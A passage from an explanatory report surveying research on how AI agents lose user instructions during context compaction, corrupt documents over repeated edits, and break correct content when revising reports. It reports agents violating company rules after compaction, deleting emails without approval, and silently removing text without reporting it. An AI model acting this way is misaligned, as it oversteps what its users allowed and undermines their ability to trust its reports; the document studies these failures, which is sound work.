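The choice of model can explain much of the remaining gap. With the same harness and prompt, Claude Opus 4.6 kept 83% per summary on the three program rules, while GPT-5.3-Codex kept 9%. Most of the low figures in CONPACT come from small or open-weight models, or from methods that don't use a language model to write a summary.

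CONPACT was also designed to make retention difficult. Its constraints were unrelated to the 100,000 tokens of filler around them, and in the main test each appeared once, as far as possible from the request for a summary. In a real session, programmers give instructions about the work in progress, may repeat them, and may give some of them shortly before the compaction.

Natural wording alone explains little about whether constraints survive. Wang and colleagues took 126 constraints from real GitHub issues (reports of bugs and missing features) and records of agents working on them. None of the six methods they tested kept more than 28.6% of the constraints. They did not test GPT-5.4-mini, so the weaker summarising models may be the main reason. The studies have no shared condition that would let us separate the effects of model, length, repetition and position.

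Both of Salle and colleagues' measurements suggest that the stronger models lose roughly a third of such instructions in a single compaction. The models in the program tasks date from early 2026, and newer ones may do better.

### Progress in files, instructions in the conversation

Salle and colleagues attribute the pattern to where information is stored. A programming agent's progress consists largely of files, which it can read again after compaction. A user's ban on internet access appears only in the conversation, so the agent cannot recover it from a half-finished program. They also suggest that a model writing a summary selects what it needs to continue the task, and an agent can continue without a rule, though not necessarily correctly.

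*CompAct-Bench* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested how much of an agent's progress is preserved in its saved files. The researchers chose tasks that an agent had solved in all three attempts, stopped a successful run partway, and had the agent continue with no more steps than the original run had left. When they stopped programming runs three-quarters of the way through and gave the agent only the saved files, without the history or a summary, it finished 71.9% of the tasks. With the untouched starting files and the same number of remaining steps, it finished 15.6%. With both the saved files and a summary, it finished 86.1%. The files therefore preserved most of the progress, and the summary supplied some of the rest.

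Web searches left no such files. The searching agent's accuracy after compaction was 52.9% when the researchers stopped it a quarter of the way through and 34.6% when they stopped it at three-quarters, by which point more of its findings depended on the summary. An agent researching a footbridge is more like the searching agent than the programming one, unless it saves notes to a file as it reads.

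Even with files, progress does not always survive. Averaged over all the tasks and twelve summarising models, the agent succeeded in 56.7% of cases. The conditions were severe, since summaries were limited to a tenth of the record's length and the agent had few spare steps for repeating lost work. In more than half of the runs that failed before using up their steps, the summary had presented an unsettled idea as established. The footbridge summary contains the same kind of error, because it omits the word "provisional".

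Prohibitions can also lose their effect while they are still in the context. In *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026), agents read a policy file early in a simulated debugging session, with no compaction. Mistral Large 3 obeyed a ban on bullet points in 73% of its replies at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but it included a required incident number in every reply. Three of the four models with enough data showed this asymmetry, while Gemma 4 31B obeyed nearly all the rules. This may be because each reply with an incident number adds an example for the model to imitate, while obeying a ban adds none. All of these rules concerned formatting, and models may respond differently to prohibitions with more serious consequences.

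### From a missing rule to a broken one

Omitting a rule from a summary does no harm if the rule never becomes relevant again, as was the case for half of the constraints dropped in the real coding sessions. Agents violated 7 of the other 24 (29%), compared with 26 of the 137 retained constraints that became relevant (19%). In the program tasks, agents broke a rule after 0.6% of the summaries that omitted it and 0.3% of those that kept it. Both differences could easily be due to chance, and Salle and colleagues do not claim that dropped rules cause violations. Claude Opus 4.6 broke a rule in 12 runs, and in 10 of them it did so before the first compaction.

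*Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) found a much clearer link by testing the rule in every scenario. Each scenario includes a company rule, such as a ban on emailing anyone outside the company, and ends with a request that would break it. Seven models never broke a rule while it was in their full context, but after one compaction they broke it in 30% of cases. Several judge models checked whether the summary had kept the rule in 81 of the compacted cases. The agents broke none of the 18 rules that survived and 40% of the 63 that did not. When the harness restored the rule word for word after compaction, violations returned to zero.

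Compaction raised violations of arbitrary company policies, such as a spending limit, by 50 percentage points, but it raised violations of rules against things models are trained to refuse, such as revealing secret keys, by only 6. The council's rule about provisional figures is like the company policies, because an agent has no reason to follow it unless told to.

Chen also had models continue from each other's summaries. In the scenarios with company policies, GLM-5.1 broke the rule in 7% of cases when continuing from its own summary and in 53% when continuing from one by DeepSeek-V4. A model that appears to follow rules well may therefore have been working from a better summary.

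### Removing old tool output instead

User instructions usually take up little of the context, so a harness can save space elsewhere. *The Complexity Trap* (Lindenbauer, Slinko and colleagues, 2025) reports preliminary measurements in which tool output made up about 84% of the tokens in an average turn of a programming agent. The paper compares two ways of shortening the agent's history on 500 programming tasks. Observation masking replaces tool output older than the last ten turns with a short placeholder and keeps the model's reasoning and actions. Summarisation condenses 21 turns at a time and leaves the latest ten intact. Both methods keep the user's original prompt word for word.

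With Qwen3-Coder 480B, the agent solved 54.8% of the tasks with masking at $0.61 each, 53.8% with summarising at $0.64, and 53.4% with its full history at $1.29. Summarising had no consistent advantage across five model configurations. Its extra cost came partly from producing the summaries and partly from longer runs, perhaps because a summary hides signs that an attempt is failing. Both methods lowered the share of tasks solved by Gemini 2.5 Flash in its thinking mode, from 40.4% with the full history to 36.4% with masking and 31.4% with summaries.

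Masking slows the growth of the record but does not stop it, so Lindenbauer and colleagues also tried masking first and summarising only after a longer stretch of work. On 50 tasks, this combination cost 7% less than masking alone and 11% less than summarising alone.

In the footbridge case, masking would remove the text of the study but keep the request that opened it, the note about page 31 and the council's instruction. The agent could then reopen the study and would still know the instruction. But if the council had put its instruction in a style guide for the agent to read, masking would remove it too, because the guide's text would be tool output. Masking would also save less in work where tools return less text than they do in programming.

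### A separate list of instructions

Wang and colleagues propose a constraint extractor that works alongside any summariser. After each user message, a small language model, Qwen3.5-9B, receives the message, the assistant's previous reply and the current list of constraints. It is prompted to judge whether an instruction would still apply if the user raised an unrelated question several turns later. If the instruction clearly would, the model writes it as one sentence, with a short excerpt of the user's text as evidence, and the software adds it to the list. The model discards unclear cases. It uses the assistant's reply only to interpret phrases such as "do that going forward", and the existing list only to avoid duplicates. At compaction, the harness places the whole list after the new summary. Because the list is stored outside the conversation, later summaries cannot alter it.

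The extractor captured 94% of the constraints in the agent sessions, 95% in the research records and 90% in the chats. To measure compliance, the researchers gave a model a request and two possible responses, one of which broke the constraint. The model chose the compliant response in 46 to 51% of cases when the constraint was absent from its context, about 54% after ordinary compaction, and 93 to 96% with the list. Reading the user messages in a 100,000-token record took at most 13 seconds.

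These results probably overstate how well the method works. In the main experiments the constraints began with "For the rest of this session", which is almost exactly what the extractor looks for. The retention score also does not penalise the extractor for recording a one-off request as a lasting rule. The extractor missed constraints on actions most often, about 12% of them, including rules against sending messages without approval. The procedure reads only user messages, so it would miss a rule in a document. It has no step for removing an instruction, so after the user in the inbox experiment approved the deletions, the instruction to wait would stay on the list.

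An agent may still disobey an instruction that was retained, as in the 13 sessions where the agent deleted emails despite the reminder. The instruction's position also matters. When gpt-oss could respond freely and use tools, it complied in 73% of cases when the constraint was at the start of a full, uncompacted record, and in 99.7% when the constraint came directly after a summary. A list placed directly after the summary moves further back in the context as new work accumulates.

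If the operator knows the rules in advance, the harness can skip extraction and reinsert the rules after every compaction, as in Chen's experiment. This took about 47 tokens, and the models still completed 99% of the permitted actions in a separate check. For irreversible actions, the harness can enforce the rule itself. The delete tool in the inbox experiment ran without separate approval, and holding each deletion for the user's confirmation would have prevented every unauthorised one. The council's rule is harder to enforce this way, because software cannot detect from the text "Replacement 4.2 million" alone that the figure is provisional.

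## What happens to a document edited many times

Files preserve a programming agent's progress through compaction only if they stay correct. An agent that edits a file by writing out the whole text again can change any part of it, and a long job may involve many such edits.

*LLM as a Broken Telephone* (Mohamed, Geng and colleagues, 2025), an early study of this kind of repetition, had small language models translate English texts of 100 to 200 words into another language and back, up to 100 times. One news item reported a fine for a lorry driver whose load of slabs fell off on a bend and wrote off a passing car worth £50,000. With Llama 3.1 8B translating through Thai, in the text after ten rounds, a bus received a $50,000 fine. After 100 rounds, a small car received $50,000 in compensation because a large rock had hit it and caused an explosion. The figure 50,000 remained in every round,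 but it changed from the value of the car to the amount of a fine and then to the amount of compensation.

On news articles, Llama's factual accuracy declined about four and a half times as steeply when translating through Thai as through French. Making the sampling less random and the prompts stricter reduced the damage. These models were small even for February 2025, and translation replaces every word, so the experiment is weak evidence of what a current agent does to a file it edits.

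### An edit and its inverse

In April 2026, Philippe Laban, Tobias Schnabel and Jennifer Neville of Microsoft Research published *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, which tests editing directly. Their benchmark, DELEGATE-52, uses documents from 52 professional fields, including accounting, subtitles, crystallography, weaving patterns and music notation.

Checking an edited document normally requires a correct version to compare it with, and someone has to produce that version for every edit. Laban and colleagues avoid this by using only edits that a second instruction can reverse. Let s be the original document, x→ an instruction and x← its inverse. The model produces

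t = LLM(s; x→), then ŝ = LLM(t; x←)

With a perfect model, ŝ would have the same content as s, so the original document serves as the answer key. The edit and its inverse form one round trip. In a relay, each round trip starts from the result of the previous one. The score after k interactions with the model is

RS@k = sim(s, ŝₖ/₂)

where ŝₖ/₂ is the document after k/2 round trips and sim is a measure of similarity between 0 and 1, usually given as a percentage. The main experiment used ten round trips, or 20 interactions.

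One document is an accounting ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation. One instruction is to split the ledger into a separate file for each category of expense, and its inverse is to merge the files into a single ledger in date order. Other pairs convert the amounts to euros and back, split the ledger by the person reimbursed, or rewrite it in the format of another accounting program. The model also receives five documents it does not need, including a chart of accounts and the organisation's expense policy.

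Suppose the ledger lists a train ticket for 312.50, and the model writes 321.50 when it copies the entry into the travel file. The merge then carries the wrong amount into the new ledger. If the next instruction is to convert everything to euros, the model may convert 321.50 correctly. But each step is a separate session in which the model sees only the current files, and none of them now contains the right amount, so the ledger will still be wrong even if the model makes no more mistakes.

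Software compares the content of the resulting ledger with that of the original. For each field, the researchers wrote a parser (a program that turns the document into structured data) and a rule for scoring the data. A recipe, for instance, becomes a list of ingredients with amounts (40% of the score), a list of steps (40%) and a list of tips (20%). Reordering the ingredients or writing 0.2 kg of butter instead of 200 g doesn't affect the score, but changing 200 g to 800 g lowers it. The researchers tested each scoring rule by removing parts of a document and requiring the score to fall at least in proportion to the amount removed.

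There are 310 of these work environments, about six per field. Each has a real document of 2,000 to 5,000 tokens, five to ten pairs of edits, and 8,000 to 12,000 tokens of related but unnecessary files, which the paper calls distractors. In the main experiment, 19 models from six companies worked without tools. They received all the files in one prompt and wrote out the changed ones in full. Most environments had fewer than ten pairs of edits, so the relays repeated some pairs.

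### Scores after 20 interactions

Every model damaged its documents, and the average score after 20 interactions was about 50%. The table shows some of the results. A critical failure is a round trip that lowers the score by at least ten points.

| Model | After 2 interactions | After 10 | After 20 | Runs with a critical failure by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8 | 86.6 | 80.9 | 38.1% |
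| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2 | 79.5 | 73.1 | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3 | 79.4 | 71.5 | 55.2% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 91.1 | 73.3 | 64.1 | 61.3% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5 | 62.1 | 48.3 | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6 | 18.8 | 14.7 | 96.4% |

The paper's best-known figure, that leading models corrupt 25% of document content, is the top three models' average loss in similarity points. A recipe's score depends on how the researchers weighted ingredients, steps and tips, so a score of 75 does not necessarily mean that a quarter of the text has errors.

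A model's score after the first round trip was a poor guide to its score after many. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 were less than half a point apart after two interactions and almost 16 points apart after 20, so a company that tried each model on one edit would have had little reason to prefer either.

Laban and colleagues call a model ready for a field if it still scores at least 98 after 20 interactions. In Python programming, 17 of the 19 models met this standard, and it was the only field in which most models did. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, met it in 11 of the 52 fields. Laban and colleagues cite earlier findings that models do best in programming and other structured fields, where software can check answers automatically and developers can use those checks in training.

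Ordinary prose fared worse than structured data. In single round trips with GPT-5.2, documents from science and engineering averaged 97.3 and everyday documents 89.9. Scores were lower for texts with more prepositions, pronouns and other small words typical of prose, and higher for texts that repeated the same patterns. Both effects were modest, about a quarter of a standard deviation. A briefing on a footbridge is closer to prose than to structured data, but it also contains figures and tables, and none of the 52 fields matches it exactly.

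### Sudden losses and quiet changes

In individual runs, a model typically returned the document almost intact for several round trips and then lost 10 to 30 points or more in a single one, although the averages in the table decline smoothly. The paper calls these large drops critical failures and attributes about 80% of the total loss to them. In its detailed results, the share ranges from 81% to 97%, depending on the model.

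For Gemini 3.1 Pro, the drops in score added up to an average of 22.2 points per run, and critical failures accounted for 19.2 of them. Only 38.1% of runs had a critical failure, so those runs lost an average of about 50 points to critical failures (19.2 / 0.381). Smaller drops accounted for the other 3 points per run. Even if they had all occurred in the runs without a critical failure, those runs would have lost less than 5 points on average. The score of 80.9 is therefore an average over a majority of documents in good condition and a minority in very bad condition, and few documents scored close to it.

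Smaller drops took about 3 to 8 points off every model's score per run, from the weakest to the strongest, while critical failures took off 19 to 94 points. Laban and colleagues conclude that stronger models are no better at avoiding small errors, but have critical failures less often and later. The finding about small errors is less certain than it looks, because a weak model that has already lost most of a document has little content left to lose to small errors.

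The researchers also separated deletion, which is omission in an edited document, from corruption. They counted elements such as ledger entries before and after editing. If n is the original number and m the number that came back, they define

coverage = min(m / n, 1)
deletion = 1 − coverage
corruption = coverage − score

with the score between 0 and 1. If a ledger with 100 entries comes back with 90 and scores 0.75, deletion accounts for 0.10 of the loss and corruption for 0.15. In the 38 fields where such a count made sense, deletion caused 70 to 73% of the loss for GPT-4o and GPT-5 Nano, but only 22 to 27% for the two Claude 4.6 models.

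The method can miss deletions, because if a model drops one entry and invents another, the count stays the same and the whole loss appears as corruption. When the researchers labelled individual failures by type in a second analysis, the difference between models was much smaller. Deletion made up 28% of failures for Claude Opus 4.6 and 43% for GPT-4o. Corruption in this analysis also included invented content, duplicates, reordering and syntax errors, some of which would be easy to spot.

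Both analyses found that most of what the leading models got wrong was still present in some form, which makes the errors harder to catch with a simple check. Counting the entries in a ledger would reveal that a third of them were missing, but not that some of the amounts were wrong.

### Longer documents, unneeded files and more edits

To study the effect of length, the researchers cut five documents of about 10,000 tokens down to five smaller sizes each and gave GPT-5.4 the same instructions for every version. After 20 interactions, its average score was 91.4 on the 1,000-token versions, 79.0 at 4,000 tokens and 59.9 at 10,000. The results are noisy because each average covers only five documents. After the first round trip, the 6,000-token versions scored higher than the smallest ones.

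Every additional 1,000 tokens of document length lowered the score by about 0.7 points after one round trip and 3.6 after ten. Laban and colleagues describe this as a snowball effect in which length and the number of interactions multiply each other's damage. But the loss grew more slowly than it would have if each round trip had added another 0.7 points, for a total of 7. It was still large, and the documents were short by office standards. The feasibility study in the footbridge example has about 32,000 tokens, three times as many as the longest document in the test.

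Unneeded files in the context did more harm in a long relay than in a short one, so a short test might make them seem harmless. Removing them raised GPT-5.4's score by 0.4 points after two interactions and by 6.3 after 20, from 71.5 to 77.8. GPT-5.2 gained 0.7 and 8.4 points. For GPT-4.1, removing the files slightly lowered the score after two interactions but raised it by 2.8 points after 20.

The researchers also extended the relays for four models to 100 interactions by repeating the same edits. GPT-5.4 lost 27 points in the first 20 interactions of these runs and another 14 in the next 80, ending at 58.7. GPT-4.1 ended at 33.3. None of the models' scores leveled off.

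The decline may have slowed partly because edits were repeated. In a separate experiment, the researchers ran relays that repeated a single pair of edits ten times. GPT-5.4 scored 87.1 after these 20 interactions, compared with 66.9 when it made varied edits to the same documents. The other three models also scored 18 to 22.5 points higher with a single pair. The two conditions differed little after one round trip, so the extra damage came from the variety of later edits. Repeatedly converting a ledger to euros probably exposes the same few weak points, while splitting it, sorting it and changing its format each expose new ones.

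In almost 15,000 single round trips with GPT-5.2, scores were lower for edits that split and merged documents or classified their contents, and higher for those that changed text locally, but these correlations were very weak, at most 0.08 in absolute value. Scores fell more clearly as the number of operations in an edit increased, from an average of 94.0 for one operation to 82.6 for five.

### A basic set of tools

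Models that write out the whole document have to copy every unchanged line correctly. An agent with tools can avoid some of this copying by changing the file with a program. Laban and colleagues therefore repeated the test with four OpenAI models in a simple harness that let the models read, write and delete files and run Python code.

After 20 interactions, all four models scored lower with tools than without them. GPT-5.4 scored 68.3 with tools and 71.5 without, GPT-5.2 scored 63.4 and 66.1, GPT-5.1 scored 52.1 and 60.5, and GPT-4.1 scored 40.4 and 49.5. For all but GPT-4.1, most of the difference was already present after the first round trip, so the tools seem to have made individual edits riskier more than they sped up the later decline.

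The harness even had an advantage, because it gave the models only the names of the distractors, and GPT-5.4 opened 16% of the distractors. If the fairer comparison is its score without tools or distractors (77.8), tools lowered its score by more than nine points.

The models often wrote files out themselves instead of editing them with code, which would have protected the text. GPT-5.4 changed files only by running code in 45% of cases and only by writing them out in 49%. GPT-4.1 used code alone in just 10%. In VentureBeat's *Frontier AI models don't just delete document content they rewrite it*, Laban explained that models cannot reliably write programs on the spot for so many kinds of file, and that when they fail, they read the file and rewrite it. He recommends tools built for a particular format, such as functions that calculate or move entries within ledger files.

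Simon Willison, a programmer who writes about language models, criticised this part of the study on Hacker News in May 2026. He argued that reading a file and writing it back is the same risky procedure with an extra step, whereas modern coding agents have tools that replace or insert a specific passage. He concluded that the results reflect the design of the harness more than the models, and that an experienced engineer could get better results. He acknowledged that a model could have used Python to replace passages.

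His point about the harness is fair, and the researchers say it was not a state-of-the-art system. It is less clear how much difference better tools would make. A developer of coding tools replied that replacing passages might not be more accurate than rewriting the file, and another commenter reported that Claude Code loses comments when it moves part of a program to a different file. Small replacements are also less useful in DELEGATE-52 than in most office work, because the researchers chose tasks that transform the whole document. An agent has to move every entry to split a ledger by category, for example. A tool that copied entries exactly would prevent the 312.50 from becoming 321.50, but one that replaced short passages would be of little use.

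### How far the test resembles ordinary editing

Since every edit must have an inverse, DELEGATE-52 leaves out much normal editing. Nobody can shorten a report, remove a section or improve its style and then recover the original from the result. DELEGATE-52 makes some other edits reversible by having the model keep a record, such as saving the old order of sections in a separate file when it reorders them. But a task like "make this recipe more appealing" has no single correct result and no exact inverse, so the method cannot score it.

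A small test with photographs shows what happens when this condition fails. Nine image models edited six pictures, for instance by redrawing one in the style of Van Gogh, and then tried to reverse each change. The best scored about 30 after 20 interactions. Once a model has repainted a photograph, much of the original detail is gone, and even a perfect model could not restore it. The low scores reflect that loss as well as the models' mistakes, which makes them weaker evidence for Laban and colleagues' claim that image models damage their material far more than text models do.

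The method can also miss errors when it is used on text. Suppose a model puts the train ticket in the file for office supplies but copies the entry correctly. The user who asked for the split would have two wrong totals. When the model merges the files by date, the ticket is back in its original position, and the score shows no damage. The paper acknowledges that a poor edit can be easy to reverse, and that its scores measure how well content survives editing, not whether each edit was good.

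A model could get a perfect score by changing nothing. To check for such shortcuts, the researchers had GPT-5.4 judge 12,409 individual steps. The models attempted the instruction, fully or in part, in 93.8% of them. In 16.7%, they carried out only part of it, which probably made the reversal easier and inflated the score.

The separate sessions can make the test harder than ordinary work. According to Laban, the models are not told which step is the inverse, and they cannot undo an edit from memory. He and his colleagues consider this realistic, since different people may work on a document on different days without its full history. But in many offices the previous version is still on disk, and an agent could compare its edited version with that one before finishing. Users would also rarely ask for ten changes and then ask to reverse them all. The results are most relevant to documents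 that a model has rewritten in full twenty times without access to an earlier version.

Nobody checked the work between steps either. Given how the losses were distributed, a person who compared each result with the previous version would often have found nothing to correct, but would occasionally have found a document missing a large part of its content. Rejecting that result and repeating the step could have kept the loss from carrying into later steps. The study did not test this, so its scores do not estimate what happens when someone reviews each edit.

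Microsoft's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability*, published in May 2026 after the paper had attracted wide attention, makes several of these points without withdrawing any of the paper's results. It describes DELEGATE-52 as a deliberate stress test and diagnostic tool that does not measure whether users get their tasks done or are satisfied. It puts the loss for strong models between roughly 19% (Gemini 3.1 Pro) and 34% (Claude Sonnet 4.6), and the average loss in Python below 1%. Microsoft adds that current products can reduce such damage with verification loops, specialised tools and human oversight. That is plausible, but the company sells AI products for office work and gives no measurements to support the claim.

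The study also has no human comparison, as commenters on Hacker News pointed out. People who had to retype a ledger twenty times would make mistakes too, though they would normally cut and paste. Another commenter said that, in everyday use, a model kept removing a crude joke from a software project's introductory file without being asked, while making unrelated edits, and did not always report it. This is one person's account, but such a change would affect the DELEGATE-52 scores only if the parser covered the sentence.

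### Newer models and other tests

The OpenAI models in the study date from November 2024 to March 2026, and newer models have since superseded all the leading ones. Scores rose quickly within that period, from 14.7 for GPT-4o to 71.5 for GPT-5.4, released 16 months later. Laban told VentureBeat that models would soon reach near-perfect scores if this pace continued, but that organisations would still need tools for their own kinds of document, because the benchmark is deliberately small.

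A different test gives some idea of how much models have improved since then. On *PLE* (2026), a set of 85 engineering tasks from October, Gemini 3.1 Pro scored about 14% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored between 47 and 51%, depending on the harness. But engineering problems require different abilities from careful copying, and AgingBench showed with summaries that a newer model can be worse than its predecessor at preserving details. The DELEGATE-52 scores no longer describe the best models, and any estimate of the difference would be a guess.

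Tests from the second half of 2026 suggest that the problem persists. *WordEval* (November 2026) tests whether agents make the requested change in a Word document and preserve the rest. Many of the eight agent systems still struggled with single edits, and even the strongest scored lower when combining several in one document. The documents were artificial, and the scores show which operations an agent can perform but don't measure how often it would fail in an office.

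*The Last Mile Is the File* (September 2026) covers office files in which some content must not change. It recommends that agents treat the limits of an edit as a constraint and inspect the protected parts afterwards, but it did not test whether this helps. Its automatic checks were sometimes too strict. One check rejected an exact, approved value because the reference contained a rounded one.

Better harnesses may reduce the amount of text a model has to handle. *LEDGER* (2026) describes a system that retrieves the parts of a document connected to an edit instead of supplying the whole text each time. Its tests include 160 cases with three to five edits that depend on one another. Sequences this short would miss much of the damage seen in DELEGATE-52, where GPT-5.4 still averaged 85.4 after six interactions.

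## Why revising a report after feedback breaks parts that were right

People who comment on a report usually ask for a missing point, a clearer layout or just a better version, and they expect the rest of the report to stay correct. DELEGATE-52 could not include such changes because they have no inverse.

### Two rates for one revision

Chen and colleagues measure the success of a revision with two rates. Both use a list of points that experts think a good report on the question should cover. A language model compares each version with the list and gives every point a score of 1 (covered), 0.5 (partly covered) or 0 (missing). Let bᵢ be the score of point i before the revision, aᵢ its score afterwards, and T the set of points that the feedback requested. Then

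incorporation rate = |{i in T : aᵢ = 1}| / |T|

break rate = |{i : bᵢ > 0 and aᵢ < bᵢ}| / |{i : bᵢ > 0}|

where the bars count the points in each set. Suppose the footbridge briefing should cover five points, and the council asks the agent to add the one about maintenance.

| Point | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Replacement would cost 4.2 million | 1 | 1 |
| The 4.2 million is provisional | 1 | 0 |
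| Repair would cost 4.9 million | 1 | 1 |
| How long the bridge would be closed | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| What maintenance a new bridge needs (requested) | 0 | 1 |

The agent added the one requested point, so the incorporation rate is 1/1 = 100%. Four points scored above zero before the revision, and one of those scores fell, so the break rate is 1/4 = 25%. If all points count equally, both versions score 3.5 out of 5. A council officer who checked only the new passage on maintenance would think the revision had succeeded.

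An agent can incorporate most of the feedback and still damage more points than it adds, because feedback usually requests few points and the report already covers many. If a report covers 12 points, a break rate of 31% damages nearly four of them, while an incorporation rate of 90% on a single request adds 0.9 points on average.

### Five agents and three kinds of feedback

In a study published in January 2026 and updated that November, Chen and colleagues gave 266 research questions to five deep research agents, all from 2025: OpenAI's (with the model o4-mini), Perplexity's Sonar, LangChain's Open Deep Research (with GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1-nano), Tongyi and DR Tulu.

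A language model played the user. For content feedback, it asked for one point the first report had missed. For format feedback, it asked for a change such as a glossary or more subheadings, which was supposed to leave the content the same. In the third condition, self-reflection, the agent was told only to reflect on its report and revise it.

| Agent | Requested content added | Break rate, content feedback | Break rate, format feedback | Break rate, self-reflection |
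|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 93.6% | 29.7% | 14.8% | 14.9% |
| Sonar | 92.6% | 34.3% | 27.8% | 20.5% |
| LangChain | 93.0% | 38.6% | 23.9% | 8.5% |
| Tongyi | 90.2% | 31.5% | 23.2% | 9.9% |
| DR Tulu | 90.3% | 23.5% | 14.0% | 11.4% |

The paper's headline figure of 16 to 28% is the range of the agents' averages over the three kinds of feedback. After content feedback, every agent except DR Tulu covered less of the expert list than before on all three sets of questions, even though it had usually just added something from that list. The drops were as large as 11.5 points out of 100.

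Format feedback gives the clearest evidence of unnecessary damage, because none of it required changing the content. Coverage still fell for every agent on every set of questions, by 1 to 16 points. In one case, the user asked for more varied sentence lengths in a report on the software company Palantir. The new version had shorter, livelier sentences but left out a paragraph explaining that the company's early revenue came mainly from government contracts.

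A model did the scoring, so some of the recorded breaks might be scoring errors. Two of the researchers checked 30 points that the model had recorded as broken, and agreed with its scores about 95% of the time for the first version and 97% for the revision, so most of these breaks seem to be real. The check did not include points recorded as intact, so it does not measure how many breaks the model missed.

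Citation faithfulness, the share of cited claims that the cited source supports, also fell in nearly every condition for the four agents that give citations. After self-reflection, 68% of Sonar's reports contained no citations at all. OpenAI's agent began with an average of 20.6 supported claims per report and lost about seven of them in a revision. DR Tulu's citations changed least. In one example, a user asked for more detail on the creative abilities of the model DeepSeek-R1. The first report cited 34 numbered references in the text. The revised one listed 20 and no longer indicated which claims they supported.

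The researchers kept giving content feedback for up to four versions of each report, on 75 questions where every agent's first report had missed at least four points. The agents consistently added about 90% of the points requested in each new message, but in the last round they still broke around 20 to 30% of the points already covered, including some that users had requested earlier. By the fourth version, Sonar's reports fully covered only 66% of all requested points, even though the earlier requests were still in the agent's context.

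Putting several comments in one message lowered the break rate. A user with three comments therefore seems to do better by sending them together, which also means fewer revisions.

### An edit plan and a separate reviser

Chen and colleagues tried two remedies on the agents from OpenAI and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the user's feedback into a step-by-step edit plan, which the agent received with a fixed instruction to carry out only those steps. In the second, Qwen3-30B replaced the research agent for the revision and could search the web up to ten times.

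After content feedback, the edit plan reduced the break rate of OpenAI's agent from 29.6% to 16.1%, and the reviser reduced it to 10.7%. DR Tulu's rate fell from 25.6% to 14.1% with the edit plan and 9.5% with the reviser. With these remedies, coverage rose after revision instead of falling or staying level. The remedies helped much less after format feedback, and break rates stayed between 12% and 17%.

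The paper concludes that such fixes are not enough. This is true for citations, whose faithfulness in OpenAI's reports fell by 22 points without a fix, 26 with the edit plan and 30 with the reviser. But for content requests, the reviser, a fairly small model with a simple prompt, prevented more than 60% of the breaks. Much of the damage was therefore avoidable with 2025 technology.

Stronger models may also break fewer of the parts that were right. The researchers ran OpenAI's larger o3-deep-research on ten questions, too few for a firm comparison, and found break rates of 19.1% after content feedback, 8.4% after format feedback and 4.6% after self-reflection.

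### Guidance helps once, then less reliably

*Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback* (Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues, June 2026) tested a more demanding kind of feedback. It described two or three weaknesses in the research, for example that the agent should consult quarterly company filings instead of annual summaries, but didn't name the missing facts, so the agent had to find them itself. The study used 50 tasks from fields such as finance, law and medicine, and ran three models in LangChain's Open Deep Research: GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4.1, both from April 2025, and the newer DeepSeek-V4-Flash.

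This study scores each point only as met or unmet, and its incorporation rate covers every unmet point, whether or not the feedback addressed it. In the five-point example, the half-covered point would probably count as unmet. The same revision would then have an incorporation rate of 1/2 = 50% and a break rate of 1/3 = 33%. The rates below are therefore not comparable with the 90% Chen and colleagues found.

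| Model | Revision | Change in score (of 100) | Incorporation rate | Break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | Self-reflection | +2.4 | 15.4% | 12.9% |
| | First guidance | +15.4 | 34.8% | 14.5% |
| | Second guidance | +1.3 | 27.5% | 18.6% |
| GPT-4.1 | Self-reflection | +0.1 | 15.6% | 14.7% |
| | First guidance | +11.4 | 36.9% | 16.9% |
| | Second guidance | −5.0 | 27.2% | 23.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Self-reflection | −0.5 | 26.2% | 16.0% |
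| | First guidance | +8.2 | 39.6% | 13.4% |
| | Second guidance | +4.0 | 31.5% | 9.0% |

The first round of guidance clearly helped all three models. An ordinary user would probably get smaller gains, because another model wrote the guidance after seeing which grading criteria the report had met and missed.

In the second round, GPT-4.1 gained 219 points across the 50 tasks and lost 281, while DeepSeek-V4-Flash gained 197 and lost only 123. Sabharwal and colleagues explain that a better report has fewer gaps left to fill and more correct content to lose. The GPT-4.1 reports that got worse had averaged 66 before the second round, compared with 45 for those that improved. Chance would also produce some of this difference, because a report that scored unusually well in one round tends to score closer to average when the agent writes it again.

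In one task, the agent had to analyse the cash flow of the exchange operator CME Group. When it revised its report after guidance, it found the correct operating cash flow for the first quarter of 2024, $892.7 million. But it also replaced the correct net income for that quarter with a wrong figure and dropped a $500 million note due in 2028 from the list of debts. Its score fell from 14.0 to 10.1.

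### Why reflection alone gains so little

During self-reflection, DeepSeek-V4-Flash met 199 points it had missed before but lost 198 it had met. The models did not identify which parts needed work. Lack of effort does not explain the result, since all three searched more than they had for the first report. The exception is LangChain's agent with GPT-4.1-mini, which gained a modest two to four points from self-reflection in both studies.

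In *RefineBench*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2025) had 34 models revise their answers to 1,000 problems, including law and humanities essays, over five turns. Without feedback, Gemini 2.5 Pro gained 1.8 points and DeepSeek-R1 lost 0.1. When the models were told which items on the marking checklist they had failed, most large models scored above 90%, and Claude Opus 4.1 reached 98.4%. The answers were much shorter than research reports, and the feedback nearly gave away the solution. But the contrast fits earlier findings, summarised in *The Self-Correction Illusion* (2026), that models have trouble finding errors but can often repair them once shown where they are.

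People can improve their answers under the same conditions. Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026), in *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, showed people and models their own first answers and let them revise without new information. On multiple-choice mathematics questions, people's average accuracy rose from 83% to 88%, while GPT-4o's fell from 80.1% to 78.7%. When the task was to infer a film rating from a review, people's errors shrank, but those of all five main models grew.

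Tao and colleagues attribute the models' failure to a lack of new information. A model derives its first answer from the question, so rereading that answer adds no information about the correct one beyond what the question already contained. This is the data processing inequality again, but it can't be the whole explanation, because the people had no new information either. They presumably used the second look to notice mistakes. The study's main models date from 2024 and early 2025, though the same pattern appeared in a smaller check with GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2.

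Unlike these models, a deep research agent can search the web for new information. This helps only if the agent searches for what its report lacks.

### Writing the whole report again

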